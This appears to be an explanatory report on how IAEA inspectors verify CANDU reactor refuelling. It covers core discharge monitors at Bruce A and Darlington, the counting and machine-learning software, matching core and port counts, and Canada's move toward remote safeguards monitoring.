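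To check that the radiation came from fuel, the team measured how quickly the signal faded when the loaded machine stood still. Contaminated equipment can also make a count rate rise and fall as it moves, but contaminants such as caesium-137 and cobalt-60 have half-lives of about 30 years and five years, so their radiation doesn't fade noticeably in an afternoon. Radiation from recently discharged fuel does, because the fuel contains many short-lived fission products. The team found three groups of radiation, with half-lives of 74.8 minutes, 15.9 minutes and 51.8 seconds. It isolated the fastest group by first subtracting the contribution of the 15.9-minute group. Shorter half-lives certainly existed, but readings taken every 10 to 11 seconds were too infrequent to resolve them.

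The half-lives give the share of each group that remains after a given time:

| Half-life | After 9 minutes | After 1 hour | After 5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51.8 seconds | 0.07% | practically none | practically none |
| 15.9 minutes | 68% | 7% | practically none |
| 74.8 minutes | 92% | 57% | 6% |

The fastest-decaying radiation from the first push had almost gone by the time of the second, which makes the two peaks easier to distinguish. The slower-decaying radiation lasted long enough for the detectors to pick up the loaded machine for hours. The team concluded that it could follow fuel for at least five to seven hours after the first push, up to its discharge into storage.

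The heavy-water detector gave similar results to the beryllium detector, and the unshielded ion chamber also showed the pushes. The shielded ion chamber registered the movements of the loaded machine but showed no peaks at the moments of discharge. The team thought the results differed because the detectors responded to different kinds of radiation and different parts of the gamma spectrum. A monitor with only a shielded ion chamber could have shown that refuelling was under way, but inspectors could not have used it to count the discharges.

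Each face of the core also needs its own detectors. With detectors at one face, the team could see many but not all of the pushes at the opposite face, and those signals were only slightly above the background. Howell and colleagues later found that refuelling at one face had an insignificant effect on detectors at the other.

### Where the neutrons came from

The team was certain that the peaks came from discharged fuel, but it could not determine the source of the neutrons in its fission chambers. The detector was designed on the assumption that gamma rays released nearly all of them inside it, from the beryllium or the heavy water. People at the IAEA who knew CANDU reactors had suggested that a push would release very few neutrons into the vault. By the time the paper appeared, the team thought that suggestion might be wrong.

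There are at least two other plausible sources. Some fission products emit neutrons for a short time after the fuel leaves the core. Gamma rays from the fuel can also release neutrons from heavy water in the channel and the fuelling machine, by the same reaction as in the detector. The measured half-life of 51.8 seconds is close to the roughly 56 seconds of bromine-87, the longest-lived of the important neutron-emitting fission products, which suggests that bromine-87 contributed. But the team did not identify the nuclides, and other fission products that emit energetic gamma rays could also have contributed.

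A count of pushes can be correct whichever source of neutrons dominates. The uncertainty matters more for using the instrument at another station and for resisting deception. If many neutrons come from outside the detector, the strength of the signal depends on the vault's walls and machinery, so figures from Bruce A may not apply elsewhere. Someone could also imitate part of the signal with a neutron source that emits few gamma rays, though the ion chambers would then show no matching rise. The paper mentions no bare fission chamber beside the others. One would have helped to show which source dominates, because it would have counted neutrons from outside without producing any from beryllium or heavy water.

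### What the operator supplied

The operator's staff gave the team accurate records of the fuelling and explained how their actions matched the data. The team could plot the data from a new disk within two to four hours, question the operators, and plan what to look for in the next refuelling. This was a good way to learn an unfamiliar signal. The explanation of the large signal was also physically convincing because it fitted the distance, the pause at half height and the decay during the journey.

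In routine safeguards, however, the inspectors are checking the operator's own declaration. If they find a peak that matches no declared push and the operator says the machine was only changing position, they need a way to test that explanation. A camera could show where the machine was, and readings from other detectors could support or contradict the explanation. The operator cooperated throughout the trial, and the paper describes no attempt to hide or imitate a push.

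The paper also gives no error rate, and it does not compare the number of pushes in the operator's records with the number the team could find in the data. At the paper's typical rate of 55 to 65 bundles a week, one reactor would have made roughly 140 to 160 pushes in five weeks, though the detectors would have been absent for some of them. Even if they had been present for 150 pushes and missed none, a standard statistical rule would put the upper limit on the miss rate at about 3 ÷ 150, or 2 percent, with 95 percent confidence. That is below the 3.5 percent of the flow that a diverter would have to take to obtain a significant quantity in a year, but the rule covers only random misses, not ones the diverter could predict.

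## Permanent core discharge monitors at Darlington

In the Bruce A trial, the detectors left the reactor whenever the fuelling trolley did. Routine safeguards needed detectors that stayed at the reactor face, and the IAEA got them at Darlington, a four-reactor Ontario Hydro station. Halbig, Monticone and colleagues (1990), in *The Design and Installation of a Core Discharge Monitor for CANDU-Type Reactors*, call the Unit 2 equipment a new type of surveillance because it measures radiation from the fuel itself, while a camera records only the motion of machinery. Klosterbuer, Halbig and colleagues (1994), in *Continuous Remote Unattended Monitoring for Safeguards Data Collection Systems*, date the four installations to November 1988 for Unit 2, July 1990 for Unit 1, and March and September 1992 for Units 3 and 4.

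Each reactor has four detector enclosures inside its containment: north-east and south-east at the east face of the core, and north-west and south-west at the west face. Each enclosure holds two fission chambers in heavy water and two ion chambers, one shielded and one bare. That makes 16 detectors per reactor and 64 for the station.

Cables run out through the containment wall to sixteen electronics units, one for each enclosure, so technicians can reach the electronics without entering the containment. Each unit, called a GRAND (for gamma ray and neutron detector), powers its detectors, takes a reading about every 11 seconds and stores it with a timestamp until a collection computer retrieves it. The detectors are harder to reach, but according to *Proof-of-Principle Measurements for an NDA-Based Core Discharge Monitor*, chambers of these types should need very little maintenance and no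 adjustment in 20 years.

Two collection computers are in a room several hundred feet from the GRANDs, and each serves eight of them. A separate "watchdog" processor controls which GRANDs send data to which computer and reports faults to the regional office almost as they happen. Inspectors collect the data every 90 days.

Without the watchdog, a recording failure the day after a visit could go unnoticed until the next visit, almost 90 days later. The IAEA would then have to account by other means for about seven significant quantities of plutonium from each affected reactor. With a fault message, it can send a technician within days.

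By March 1994 the sixteen GRANDs had been in place for a combined total of about 50 years, going by their installation dates. Klosterbuer and colleagues count 77 operating years for all the radiation monitors of this kind that they list, so Darlington supplied most of the experience. They give no failure rate, so it is unclear how much of that time the monitors were producing usable records.

### Duplicated detectors and crossed wires

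A GRAND has five input channels for four detectors, and one of the four is at the other end of the reactor. Howell and colleagues explain the arrangement. For the north-east unit it looks like this:

| Channel | What it records |
|---|---|
| Fission chamber A | The first neutron detector in the north-east enclosure |
| Fission chamber B | The same detector again |
| Fission chamber C | The second neutron detector in the *north-west* enclosure, at the opposite face |
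| Ion chamber 1 | The unshielded ion chamber in the north-east enclosure |
| Ion chamber 2 | The shielded ion chamber in the north-east enclosure |

The north-west unit in turn records the second neutron detector from the north-east enclosure, and the two southern units share detectors in the same way. This is meant to keep each enclosure monitored if its own GRAND fails.

If the north-east GRAND stops working, the east face loses four of its ten channels. Of the remaining six, five come from the south-east enclosure and one comes from the north-east enclosure through the unit on the west side. If both eastern GRANDs failed, the western ones would still record two neutron detectors at the east face. Wiring the spare detectors to the neighbouring unit on the same face would have needed less cable, but losing both units would then have left that face unmonitored.

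Channel B has a different purpose, which Larson and colleagues give as possible tamper detection. It records the same detector as channel A, so it provides no backup if that detector fails. But the two channels should rise and fall together. If A shows a spike and B does not, there has been a fault or interference with the signal somewhere between the detector and the stored reading.

The different types of detector provide another check. Halbig and colleagues had inspectors look for the radiation signature of fuel in the main detector, and then for the proper ratios between its signal and those of the other detectors. To imitate or hide a push, someone would have to get these ratios right at two enclosures.

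A person could try to hide a push by putting shielding in front of an enclosure, which would weaken the signals from all four detectors at once. But the shielding would also weaken the steady background from the reactor, so that enclosure would appear to show the reactor losing power while the other three showed no change.

The crossed cables also have a weakness, because the cables of each pair of enclosures meet in a splice box, where one accident or intruder could affect detectors from both faces. Klosterbuer and colleagues mention seals, special racks and visible cable runs among the protections unattended systems may need. A visible cable lets an inspector see whether anyone has attached something to it.

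All this duplication made the system complex. In *Performance Results from the First Integrated NDA VXI Safeguards System*, Bot and Messner (1997) describe a core discharge monitor at a multi-unit CANDU station whose 64 detectors match Darlington's. They call it "quite successful" but very complex, with three main computers and 17 other pieces of computerised equipment spread over a kilometre of the plant. It also needed expensive custom software that was hard to reuse at other stations. Twenty computerised devices is a lot for one measurement, though Bot and Messner had a reason to dwell on the system's faults because they were presenting its replacement.

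### Genuine data and complete data

Inspectors at Darlington copied the data onto disks and took the disks away. Klosterbuer and colleagues saw advantages in collecting the data centrally, perhaps even reviewing them at IAEA headquarters in Vienna. They pointed out that the IAEA would then have to establish that the data came from the system and that all the data from the system had arrived.

Authentication guards against invented data. Somebody might disconnect the line from the station and attach a computer that sends the readings of a quiet reactor. The usual defence is for the instrument to calculate a short authentication code from each message and a secret key. The receiver, who also holds the key, repeats the calculation to check the code. An intruder without the key cannot produce a code that matches an invented message.

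Such a code does not protect against omission. Suppose an operator discharges two undeclared bundles at 2:10 a.m. and blocks every message from 2:05 to 2:30. Each message that reaches the IAEA still has a valid code, but the blocked messages contained the only evidence of the discharge.

A running number inside each authenticated message would reveal missing messages better than gaps in the time stamps, which are normal because the GRANDs discard most readings when little is happening. If message 4,119 is followed by 4,142, then 22 are missing, however quiet the reactor was. The instrument would also have to send something at regular intervals, because otherwise a long quiet period would look the same as a blocked line.

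Halbig and colleagues gave the Darlington GRANDs some detector authentication and authenticated communication with the central computer. Four years later, Klosterbuer and colleagues wrote that, in their unattended systems generally, seals and hand-carried disks provided authentication between the parts. Either method protects the record only from the point where it is applied. A GRAND that receives false pulses on a detector cable will time-stamp, store and authenticate them like any others, so inspectors still need the duplicate channels, the signal ratios and the seals.

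### Readings that add nothing

A day has 86,400 seconds, so a reading every 11 seconds gives about 7,855 a day from each channel. With five channels on each of its four GRANDs, a reactor has 20 channels:

- 7,855 × 20 ≈ 157,000 readings a day
- 157,000 × 30 ≈ 4.7 million readings in 30 days

At the usual discharge rate, those 30 days contain only about 120 to 140 pushes. An inspector would have to find them among 4.7 million numbers, and repeat the search for each of Darlington's four reactors.

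The GRANDs therefore remove what Klosterbuer and colleagues call statistically insignificant data before passing the rest on. At Bruce A, the background is about 13,000 counts per reading, and chance alone causes differences of about 1 percent. If one reading is 13,000 and the next three are 13,090, 12,950 and 13,070, the three later readings add no significant information. A filter can drop them, and anyone who plots the stored data can draw a flat line across the gap. The filter keeps a reading of 40,000 because chance would not explain so large a difference.

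A filter of this kind can detect a slow rise by comparing each reading with the last stored one, because small steps add up until the total exceeds the limit. If it compared each reading with the one just before, a signal could rise by half a percent at a time and every step would look insignificant.

Howell and colleagues put the data from each reactor over 90 days at about 100 megabytes before filtering and 10 to 20 megabytes after. Filtering solved the storage problem, but an inspector still had to page through three months of graphs for each reactor and count the spikes by eye.

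### Software to find the pushes

Larson and colleagues wrote a prototype program, CDM Analysis, to do some of this work. They had about 30 days of data from one reactor. They do not name the station, but its layout is Darlington's, and their graphs are labelled "Reactor 2" and dated November 1990. The reactor was starting up at the time, and its operators were shuffling fuel, which differs from normal refuelling.

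The program goes through the data twice. On the first pass, it averages the readings over a sliding window and flags every point more than 10 percent above or below that average. With a background of 13,000 counts, the limits are 14,300 and 11,700. Chance variation of about 1 percent will almost never reach them, but a turn of the fuelling machine's magazine or the decay of fuel inside the machine can, so the first pass flags a huge number of points.

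The second pass uses only the flagged points. It groups points close together in time into one event and marks the highest point as the middle. A push that raises twenty successive readings therefore appears in the list as one event.

To find only the pushes, the program uses a threshold of 50 percent instead of 10. In the example, a reading would have to exceed 19,500. At Bruce A, peaks were three to nine times the level they rose from. Even the lowest would have reached about 39,000 in the example, so an ordinary push would easily exceed the threshold.

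Grouping the points is harder to get right. If the program joins points over too long a period, it counts two pushes in quick succession as one. If the period is too short, it counts one push with an uneven peak as two. An undercount is worse for safeguards because it could hide an undeclared push, while an overcount is a nuisance because an inspector has to find out why the operator declared fewer pushes.

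A change in reactor power can also pass the 50 percent mark. One report from the program shows the reactor rising in one afternoon to about 10, 21, 33, 51 and then 100 percent of full power. The step from 33.1 to 50.9 percent raised the reactor's output by 54 percent, and the background radiation rose with it. After a power change the background stays at its new level, whereas the signal from a push falls again. The program marks the start of a power change where the average background begins to climb or fall steeply, and the end where it levels off. It shows pushes and power changes on the screen in different colours.

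This also lets the program monitor reactor power. It treats the average background at full power, with no fuel outside the core, as 100 percent and expresses later averages as a percentage of it. Larson and colleagues reported that this was accurate to within 5 percent using one channel of one detector. They recommended averaging all 20 channels, which would improve accuracy and reveal any channel whose readings differed from the rest. An independent power reading is useful to inspectors because a reactor's power history determines how much plutonium it makes. But inspectors would need the operator's figures or some other measurement to know when the reactor was at full power and set the scale.

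Howell and colleagues wrote that the higher threshold finds all the fuelling spikes in a set of data, and both papers describe the program as performing well. Neither compares the program's total with the operator's list of pushes, so readers cannot tell from them how many pushes it missed or falsely reported. Larson and colleagues warned inspectors not to use it as a substitute for examining all the data, because it could identify times that deserved attention but could not explain what had happened then.

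### Clocks that disagreed

A real push should appear in all the working channels at that face at the same moment. Larson and colleagues wanted the program to check this, both to find faulty channels and to detect tampering. This was difficult because each GRAND had its own clock and nothing synchronized them.

To match events between two units at the same face, the program takes an event from one and looks for the highest spike near that time in the other. This works as long as the two clocks roughly agree. At Bruce A the first two pushes were nine minutes apart, so the program would match a push to the wrong spike if the clocks differed by more than four and a half minutes.

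The method fails between opposite faces, because a push at the east face leaves no clear spike in the western detectors. The crossed wires were useful again here, since the north-west GRAND receives the signal of one north-east detector on its channel C. If the north-east GRAND records a push at 10:00:00 by its own clock and the north-west GRAND records the same push on channel C at 10:03:20, the north-west clock is 200 seconds ahead. The program can then check the other north-west channels at 10:03:20 to see what the western detectors registered at the moment of the push.

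The sampling limits the correction's accuracy to about 11 seconds. The correction also requires a push, so nobody would notice two clocks drifting apart during a long period without one.

### Why a formula could not find the channel

Operators declare which channel they refuel. If the detectors could show where a push came from, inspectors would be able to check this as well as the number of pushes. In principle the nearer enclosure should give the larger spike. If radiation weakens with the square of the distance, and *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the distances from the fuel to the two enclosures at that face, the spike heights *S*₁ and *S*₂ should obey

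*S*₁ ÷ *S*₂ = (*R*₂ ÷ *R*₁)²

The strength of the fuel cancels out, which is convenient because it differs from one pair of bundles to the next.

Even perfect data would not identify one channel this way. If the two enclosures were at equal height on either side of the reactor face, all the channels in the vertical line midway between them would be equally far from both and give a ratio close to 1. For any other ratio, the possible positions would lie on a circle around one of the enclosures, and several channels might be on or near it. At Darlington the southern enclosures stood higher than the northern ones, which tilts this pattern, but different channels can still give the same ratio.

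Larson and colleagues fitted a fuller formula, with a correction for each detector and an additional term that weakened in proportion to distance. The additional term made almost no difference, and the measurements scattered too widely around the fitted values for the formula to give an exact location.

The problem was worst in the ion chambers. A fission chamber's reading covers the whole interval of about 11 seconds, but the GRAND sampled the ion chambers only briefly in each interval, so the height of a spike depended on when the sample fell. The team tried using the area under each spike instead of its height, but this did not help, because the spikes have no well-defined shape and the decay of fuel in the machine runs into their tails. Larson and colleagues recommended more frequent sampling and ion-chamber readings that represent the whole interval.

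### What the neural networks learned

Since a formula did not work, the team tried neural networks, programs that adjust a large set of internal weights until their answers fit a set of examples. The networks were trained to find the general area of a push rather than the exact fuel channel. One sorted pushes into eight regions of the reactor face, and another into four quadrants. Each used the readings from the ten detector channels that monitor that face.

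A third network estimated burnup, the energy the fuel has produced per kilogram of uranium. Burnup estimates could help inspectors detect short burns like those alleged at KANUPP. Each push discharges two bundles together, so the network could only place their combined burnup in one of four groups.

The 30 days contained about 170 discharge events from 90 channels. Both papers give the reactor 460 channels, although Darlington's reactors have 480; either way the events came from about a fifth of the core. The team trained and tested the networks on 88 events from the east face. The results depend a good deal on whether one counts the events that the networks had already seen in training:

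| Task | Correct among all 88 events | Correct among events not used in training | Expected from even guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one of eight regions | 72 (82%) | 9 of 25 (36%) | 12.5% |
| Choose one of four quadrants | 68 (77%) | About two thirds of 56 | 25% |
| Choose one of four burnup groups | 81 (92%) | 33 of 40 (82%) | 25% |

Howell and colleagues report the 82 and 92 percent as the networks' accuracy, and describe the 82 percent as the result on a test set. The fuller account by Larson and colleagues shows that 63 of the 88 events in the eight-region test were training examples. A network can get training examples right by fitting them closely, without learning anything that applies to other pushes. An inspector needs the network to work on new events, and on those the eight-region network was wrong nearly two times in three. That is still better than guessing, so the spike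 heights contain some information about location.

The quadrant network did better on new events but would not have been much use as a check. If it is wrong a third of the time, then in a month of about 130 pushes its output will conflict with the operator's declarations about 43 times, even if they are all true. An inspector who had to investigate every conflict would soon ignore them. The network also could not reveal a false declaration that gave the wrong channel but the right quadrant.

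The burnup result looks much stronger, but the start-up data made the task unusually easy. In normal operation, the height of a spike depends not only on the bundles' burnup but also on the channel, their position in it and their recent history in the core. Much of this variation was absent during the start-up shuffling because the discharged bundles had not moved through different positions. Larson and colleagues say this partly explains the good performance.

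They nevertheless thought, but had not shown, that accuracy of up to 100 percent might be possible for both location and burnup, given pushes from every channel and a full cycle of fuel through all 13 positions in each. Testing this would have been slow, because a core of 460 channels with 13 bundles each holds 5,980 bundles, and replacing them at 60 a week takes almost two years.

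## Matching two counts: the integrated monitor, review software and machine learning

Every irradiated bundle should appear twice in the IAEA's records, once at the core and once at the port, so inspectors can compare the two totals with each other and with the operator's declaration. This comparison covers only fuel that takes the normal route, so the IAEA still needs the monitors at other openings that *Nuclear Security Applications of Antineutrino Detectors* (2009) lists alongside the two counters.

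A second count makes most errors visible. Suppose each counter independently misses one pair of bundles in a hundred. A reactor that discharges 60 bundles a week makes 1,560 pushes a year, so each counter would miss about 16 of them. Nearly all of these misses would show up as a disagreement between the counters, about 31 times a year. The number of pushes that both counters missed would be tiny:

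1,560 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.16 a year, or roughly one every six years

The price is some 31 discrepancies a year at each reactor that inspectors have to explain, even if the operator is entirely honest.

### Four refuellings and two missing bundles

The totals often differ for a while because the fuelling machine takes time to carry its load to the port. At Bruce A, the fuel had been in the machine for about five hours when the first pair went into storage. The running difference between the totals should equal the number of bundles in the machine. The record below uses invented numbers to show four refuellings of eight bundles each, starting with an empty machine.

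| Time | Event | Total out of the core | Total through the port | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday noon | Four pushes at one channel | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Monday 5 p.m. | Machine unloads at the port | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Tuesday 10 p.m. | Four pushes | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Wednesday 9 a.m. | Machine unloads | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Thursday noon | Four pushes | 24 | 16 | 8 |
| Thursday 5 p.m. | Machine unloads | 24 | 22 | 2 |
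| Friday noon | Four pushes | 32 | 22 | 10 |
| Friday 5 p.m. | Machine unloads | 32 | 30 | 2 |

Monday's totals match by the evening. Tuesday's load stays in the machine overnight. This is harmless, but software that compared daily totals would report eight bundles missing on Tuesday and eight too many on Wednesday.

On Thursday the difference falls only to two. This could be another delay, with two bundles still in the machine. That becomes less likely on Friday, when the machine collects eight more bundles and delivers eight, and the difference returns to two instead of zero.

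An inspector would start with the existing records. Each push moves two bundles, which pass through the port together, so a single error at either counter would explain the difference. The core monitor's software may have counted a movement of the loaded machine as a push. The inspector can check whether Thursday's data show four distinct peaks and whether all the detectors at that reactor face show them in the usual proportions. A dead tube or an incomplete passage in the port counter's log for Thursday afternoon would suggest that the counter missed a pair.

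The operator's declaration changes how worrying the difference is. If the operator declared eight bundles on Thursday, the core count is probably right. The port counter may have missed a pair, or the operator may be able to show the inspector where the two bundles are. If the operator declared only six, there may have been no fourth push. But if there was a fourth push, two bundles left the reactor without appearing in the operator's books or in the bay.

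The inspector would then check Thursday's camera images and the yes/no monitors at the other ports, and ask the operator to show that the machine is empty. By Friday the core monitor is little help in confirming that, because the radiation the Bruce A team tracked fades within hours. If no explanation holds up, the IAEA may have to verify the stock in the bay.

Bundles that go back from the bay to the reactor can produce the same figures innocently. The full sum is therefore:

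bundles in the machine = out of the core + back from the bay − into the bay − irradiated bundles reloaded into the core

Suppose the operator takes two bundles back from the bay and reloads them. An inspector who leaves out the last term will find a permanent difference of two, as on Thursday. The port counter can register the return, but the inspector may have to rely on the operator to report the reload.

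At a station where several reactors share a storage area, the port total has to match the sum of all the core totals. If a machine collects fuel from two reactors and the port total is then two bundles short, the totals alone won't show which reactor the missing bundles came from.

Matching totals can also mislead. If somebody hides a push from the core monitor and takes the fuel out by an unwatched route, both counters miss the same two bundles. If somebody replaces two bundles on the way to the port with two other strongly radioactive objects of the right size, both totals are still as expected. A match is good evidence of how many objects moved along a route that the instruments cover, but little evidence of anything else.

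### One system for both counters

Comparing the counts is laborious if each instrument has its own computer, software and file format. In the 1990s the Canadian Safeguards Support Program, through which Canada develops equipment for the IAEA, sponsored the VIFM, a monitor that could run both instruments. Bot and Messner give its full name as "VXI Irradiated Fuel Monitor", while Truong, Keeffe and colleagues, in *Inspector Training for VIFM Equipment*, give it as "VXI Integrated Fuel Monitor". VXI is an industry standard for instrument cards that plug into a common chassis. The IAEA's advisers had recommended VXI as the first choice for unattended systems.

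A VIFM can take from one to 96 detectors without redesigning its hardware or software, so one system could accommodate all 64 detectors at Darlington. The core discharge monitor and the bundle counter share a main computer, data-acquisition equipment and a user interface. The same cabinet can also serve yes/no monitors.

The first units went into several power plants in early 1997. Some were simple bundle counters, while others combined up to five measuring systems in one cabinet. All used the same components. Cabling is a large part of any retrofit, and at one group of installations engineers connected the detectors with ordinary reactor-control cable. This made monitoring possible where it had been technically infeasible or too expensive.

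Bot and Messner also report finer time resolution than any existing IAEA system had. They thought it might let inspectors analyse the detailed shape of a signal and learn more about how the fuel moved. They still listed precise timekeeping as a future addition, along with stronger authentication, fast remote transmission and video. Precise timekeeping would help with matching, since inspectors at Darlington had to compare records from units whose clocks disagreed.

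A shared computer or power supply can stop both counters at once, a disadvantage that Bot and Messner do not discuss in their abstract. The estimate of one doubly missed push in six years assumed that the counters fail independently. At 60 bundles a week, a reactor makes about four pushes a day, so a one-day outage would lose more pushes from both records than independent random misses would in 25 years. Inspectors would see the gap, and local storage in the data-acquisition modules could reduce it. But matching the counts would not reveal what happened during the outage, so the IAEA would have to rely on cameras, seals and the stock in the bay.

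Inspectors using the VIFM also still needed judgement. Truong and colleagues describe a training programme for an inspectorate that was losing many of its most experienced people to retirement. Inspectors studied at their own pace from a CD-ROM, then attended a two-day workshop. On the second day they analysed real data from a core discharge monitor and compared their interpretations with those of an expert from the manufacturer. Truong and colleagues do not report how often the inspectors agreed with the expert. That would have been useful, because if two trained people can read a different number of pushes from the same graph, some mismatches with the port count will come from how the graph was read.

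### Software that compares the records

The IAEA's review software for core discharges originally counted bundles by searching the core monitor's data for a characteristic signal. The IAEA later moved this work to the Integrated Review and Analysis Package (IRAP), which can merge the core results with those from the bundle counter.

IRAP grew out of a program called CRISP and was designed for more than CANDU reactors. *Joint Partnership* (Smejkal, Nordquist and colleagues, 2014) describes a 2013 agreement between the IAEA and Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, to develop IRAP together. IRAP analyses data from several sensors and compares the results with the item movements the plant operator declared. Selected IAEA inspectors were to test the first release, while Euratom checked that changes had not introduced new faults.

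By 2018 the software used data from radiation monitors, electronic seals and surveillance systems. Smejkal and colleagues (2018) explain in *IRAP* that inspectorates had become much better at collecting and storing data than at analysing them. For Thursday's missing pair, a combined display could save an inspector a lot of searching by showing that afternoon's radiation peaks, port log, seal records and camera images in one place.

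Putting the two counts in one place doesn't make them independent, however. A program might use the port count to interpret an unclear core signal. If the signal could mean six bundles or eight, and the program records six because six went through the port, the totals will match only because one was used to set the other. For the comparison to be useful, the software has to determine the core count before it uses the port count. Alessandrello and colleagues write in their abstract that IRAP merges the two results, but they don't say there whether it determines the core count first.

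### Counting with the fuel-separator method

IRAP's combined analysis did not work well at some CANDU stations that use what Alessandrello and colleagues call the fuel-separator method. The core signal there was hard to interpret and to split into the contributions of separate bundles.

The abstract gives no physical reason, but a possible one is the way some fuelling machines work. Separators hold back the column of bundles coming out of the channel while the machine stores the leading pair. Pairs may therefore reach the machine in quick succession, or stop and start on the way, so that their signals overlap.

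At Bruce A, the second push came nine minutes after the first, when the fastest-decaying radiation from the first had almost gone. If the second push had come after 30 seconds, 67 percent of that radiation would have remained. The second pair might then have appeared only as a bump on the side of the first peak, and a program that counts peaks could easily have recorded the two pairs as one.

The IAEA tried three kinds of machine-learning program on the problem. The team first reduced the raw neutron and gamma counts to a set of features. These might include the height of a peak, how fast it rises and the ratio of neutrons to gamma rays, though the abstract does not list them. The team then compared:

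- a recurrent neural network, which processes a series of readings in order and carries information forward from earlier ones
- a decision tree, which classifies a signal by asking a fixed sequence of questions about its features
- a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees

The recurrent network gave good results but needed a lot of computing and was harder to build into IRAP. The decision tree and the random forest did as well or better. The IAEA chose the decision tree as the main method for these stations, partly because people can understand its results and programmers can rewrite it in any language.

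A hypothetical decision tree might check whether the neutron count doubled within 30 seconds, then whether the ion-chamber current rose at the same time, and then whether the signal began to fall within two minutes. If all three are true, it records one pair. When an operator disputes the count, the inspector can go through the checks and see which one determined the result. That is difficult with a recurrent network because its output depends on a large number of weights.

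According to the abstract, the algorithms count bundles at the core "with an efficiency greater than 20% if compared to traditional algorithms". This figure compares the new software with the older software and is not the percentage of bundles counted correctly. The abstract gives no absolute accuracy, baseline, error rate or number of test events.

Even if "efficiency" means the share of bundles counted correctly, the claimed increase could be 20 percent or 20 percentage points. If the older software found 75 of every 100 bundles, the newer software would find 90 in the first case and 95 in the second. If the older software found 50, the newer software would find 60 or 70, which would be poor for safeguards.

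Under either meaning, the claim implies that the older software miscounted at least 17 percent of bundles at these stations. No program can count more than 100 percent of bundles correctly, so an improvement of over 20 percent is possible only if the old figure was below 100 ÷ 1.2, or about 83 percent. The automatic core count alone would then have been inadequate there, because a diverter needs only about 14 percent of a reactor's flow to obtain a significant quantity in three months. Inspectors could still read the graphs themselves and use the port count. These conclusions don't follow if "efficiency" refers to computing time or inspectors' labour.

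It is also unclear how the training examples were labeled with the number of bundles that really came out. If the labels come from the operator's declarations, the program learns to reproduce those declarations, including any false ones. If they come from the port counter, its errors carry over into the core count. An expert could label the graphs independently, but the information in the signals would limit the accuracy of those labels.

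Machine learning was applied to this task at least once between the Darlington networks of the early 1990s and the IAEA's attempt. *Classification of Safety Events at Nuclear Sites using Large Language Models* (2024) lists in its references a 2006 work by Jozef Budzinski on using machine learning to verify CANDU refuelling.

### How often the counts are wrong

The papers on the Bruce A trial and the Darlington monitors, and the abstracts on the VIFM and the 2021 classifiers, give no rate of missed or false counts in routine service. They also do not report how often the core and port totals disagreed, or how much of the record inspectors found inconclusive. Any accuracy figure quoted for CANDU counting should therefore come with its source.

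The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Regulatory Oversight Report for Canadian Nuclear Power Generating Sites for 2023* records that safeguards inspection results were acceptable to the IAEA. This result is for the safeguards system as a whole. It suggests that inspectors resolved any important discrepancies they found, but it doesn't show how many there were or whether the counters, the cameras or a site visit resolved them.

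The IAEA could estimate the error rates from its own records by a method that biologists use to estimate animal populations from two incomplete surveys. Suppose that in a year the core monitor records *n*₁ = 1,540 pairs of bundles and the port counter *n*₂ = 1,550, and that software can match *m* = 1,530 of them in time. Then:

- the port counter caught 1,530 of the 1,540 pairs known from the core, and so missed about 0.6 percent
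- the core monitor caught 1,530 of the 1,550 pairs known from the port, and so missed about 1.3 percent
- the true number of pairs was about *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m* = 1,540 × 1,550 ÷ 1,530 ≈ 1,560

These figures are invented. The method assumes that the counters err independently, that every recorded event is real and that all the fuel takes the normal route. An outage of a shared computer would break the first assumption, and a diversion could break the last. The method would still give a far better idea of reliability than any of the published papers, and it would need no new instruments. Inspectors would have to record each mismatch and how they resolved it, because the error is no longer visible once the total is corrected.

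### Remote monitoring in Canada

In Canada the counters are part of a system that relies increasingly on equipment and less on regular visits. In *Canada's Experience with Safeguards-By-Design (SBD) for Small Modular Reactors (SMR)*, Kanasewich traces this change to 2005, when the IAEA first reached its "broader conclusion" for Canada. This means that the IAEA found no sign of diversion or of undeclared nuclear activities, and could conclude that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful use. It could then plan inspections around the country as a whole, with less emphasis on fixed criteria for each type of plant. A CNSC results table lists the broader conclusion as met in each of the three financial years from 2021–22 to 2023–24.

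In practice, Whitlock and Trask write, inspections can be less frequent and take place at random times. An operator who cannot predict a visit has to keep records and fuel in order all the time. Remote monitoring covers the time between visits. If a camera or radiation monitor can send its data, the IAEA no longer has to wait for someone to collect a disk.

The current step is the CANDU Equipment Based Approach, which focuses on spent-fuel transfers, including loading fuel from the bays into dry storage. These transfers now involve about 30 unannounced inspections a year. The IAEA and the Canadian regulator are adding cameras and unattended monitors at all of Canada's operating CANDU stations, and Kanasewich writes that this may reduce the need for inspectors to be present.

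Kanasewich expects the project to take five years and cost several million dollars. The stations have the same type of reactor, but their ages and layouts differ, so each needs its own equipment and design changes. The IAEA, the regulator and the operator also have to negotiate who pays, and the equipment must not interfere with the plant's safety or operation. A small saving in inspectors' time at one station might not justify this expense and effort, but the project covers a national fleet with many years of transfers ahead.

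More cameras also produce more images to review. *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System* (Thomas, Pollack and colleagues, 2024) describes IAEA software that finds spent-fuel casks moving from CANDU ponds to dry storage, an especially burdensome part of the review for inspectors. Neural networks on dedicated servers examine remotely transmitted images and flag likely movements. The software can also start the inspector's report by listing relevant activities. Inspectors then examine the flagged events and decide what they mean.

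Thomas and colleagues report that in tests the networks were far more accurate than the usual motion-detection program, but their abstract gives no figure. The kind of error matters as much as the error rate. A false alarm wastes a few minutes of an inspector's time, while a missed cask may carry many bundles out of the bay with no entry in the report. Inspectors who review only the flagged images would probably not notice the miss, so they also need to examine some unflagged ones, or compare the detected movements with the declared transfers and the change in the bay's stock.

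### Adding the plant's own data

In 2011, Whitlock and Trask of Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, which developed the CANDU, proposed using a different source of evidence, the data that a station's control system already records. These include the positions of the fuelling machines and control mechanisms, neutron flux, pressures and temperatures. The IAEA could look at these data, but in practice did so only when investigating an anomaly. Under their proposal, called operational transparency, it would receive the data continuously and analyse them in near-real time.

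IAEA software at the plant or in Vienna would reduce hundreds of signals to fewer than ten warning flags. For one check, the software would use flux measurements and other core readings to work out which refuelling to expect, much as the operator does. It would then compare the expected refuelling with the movements of the fuelling machine and the record of the core discharge monitor. Inspectors would become involved only if there was a significant difference.

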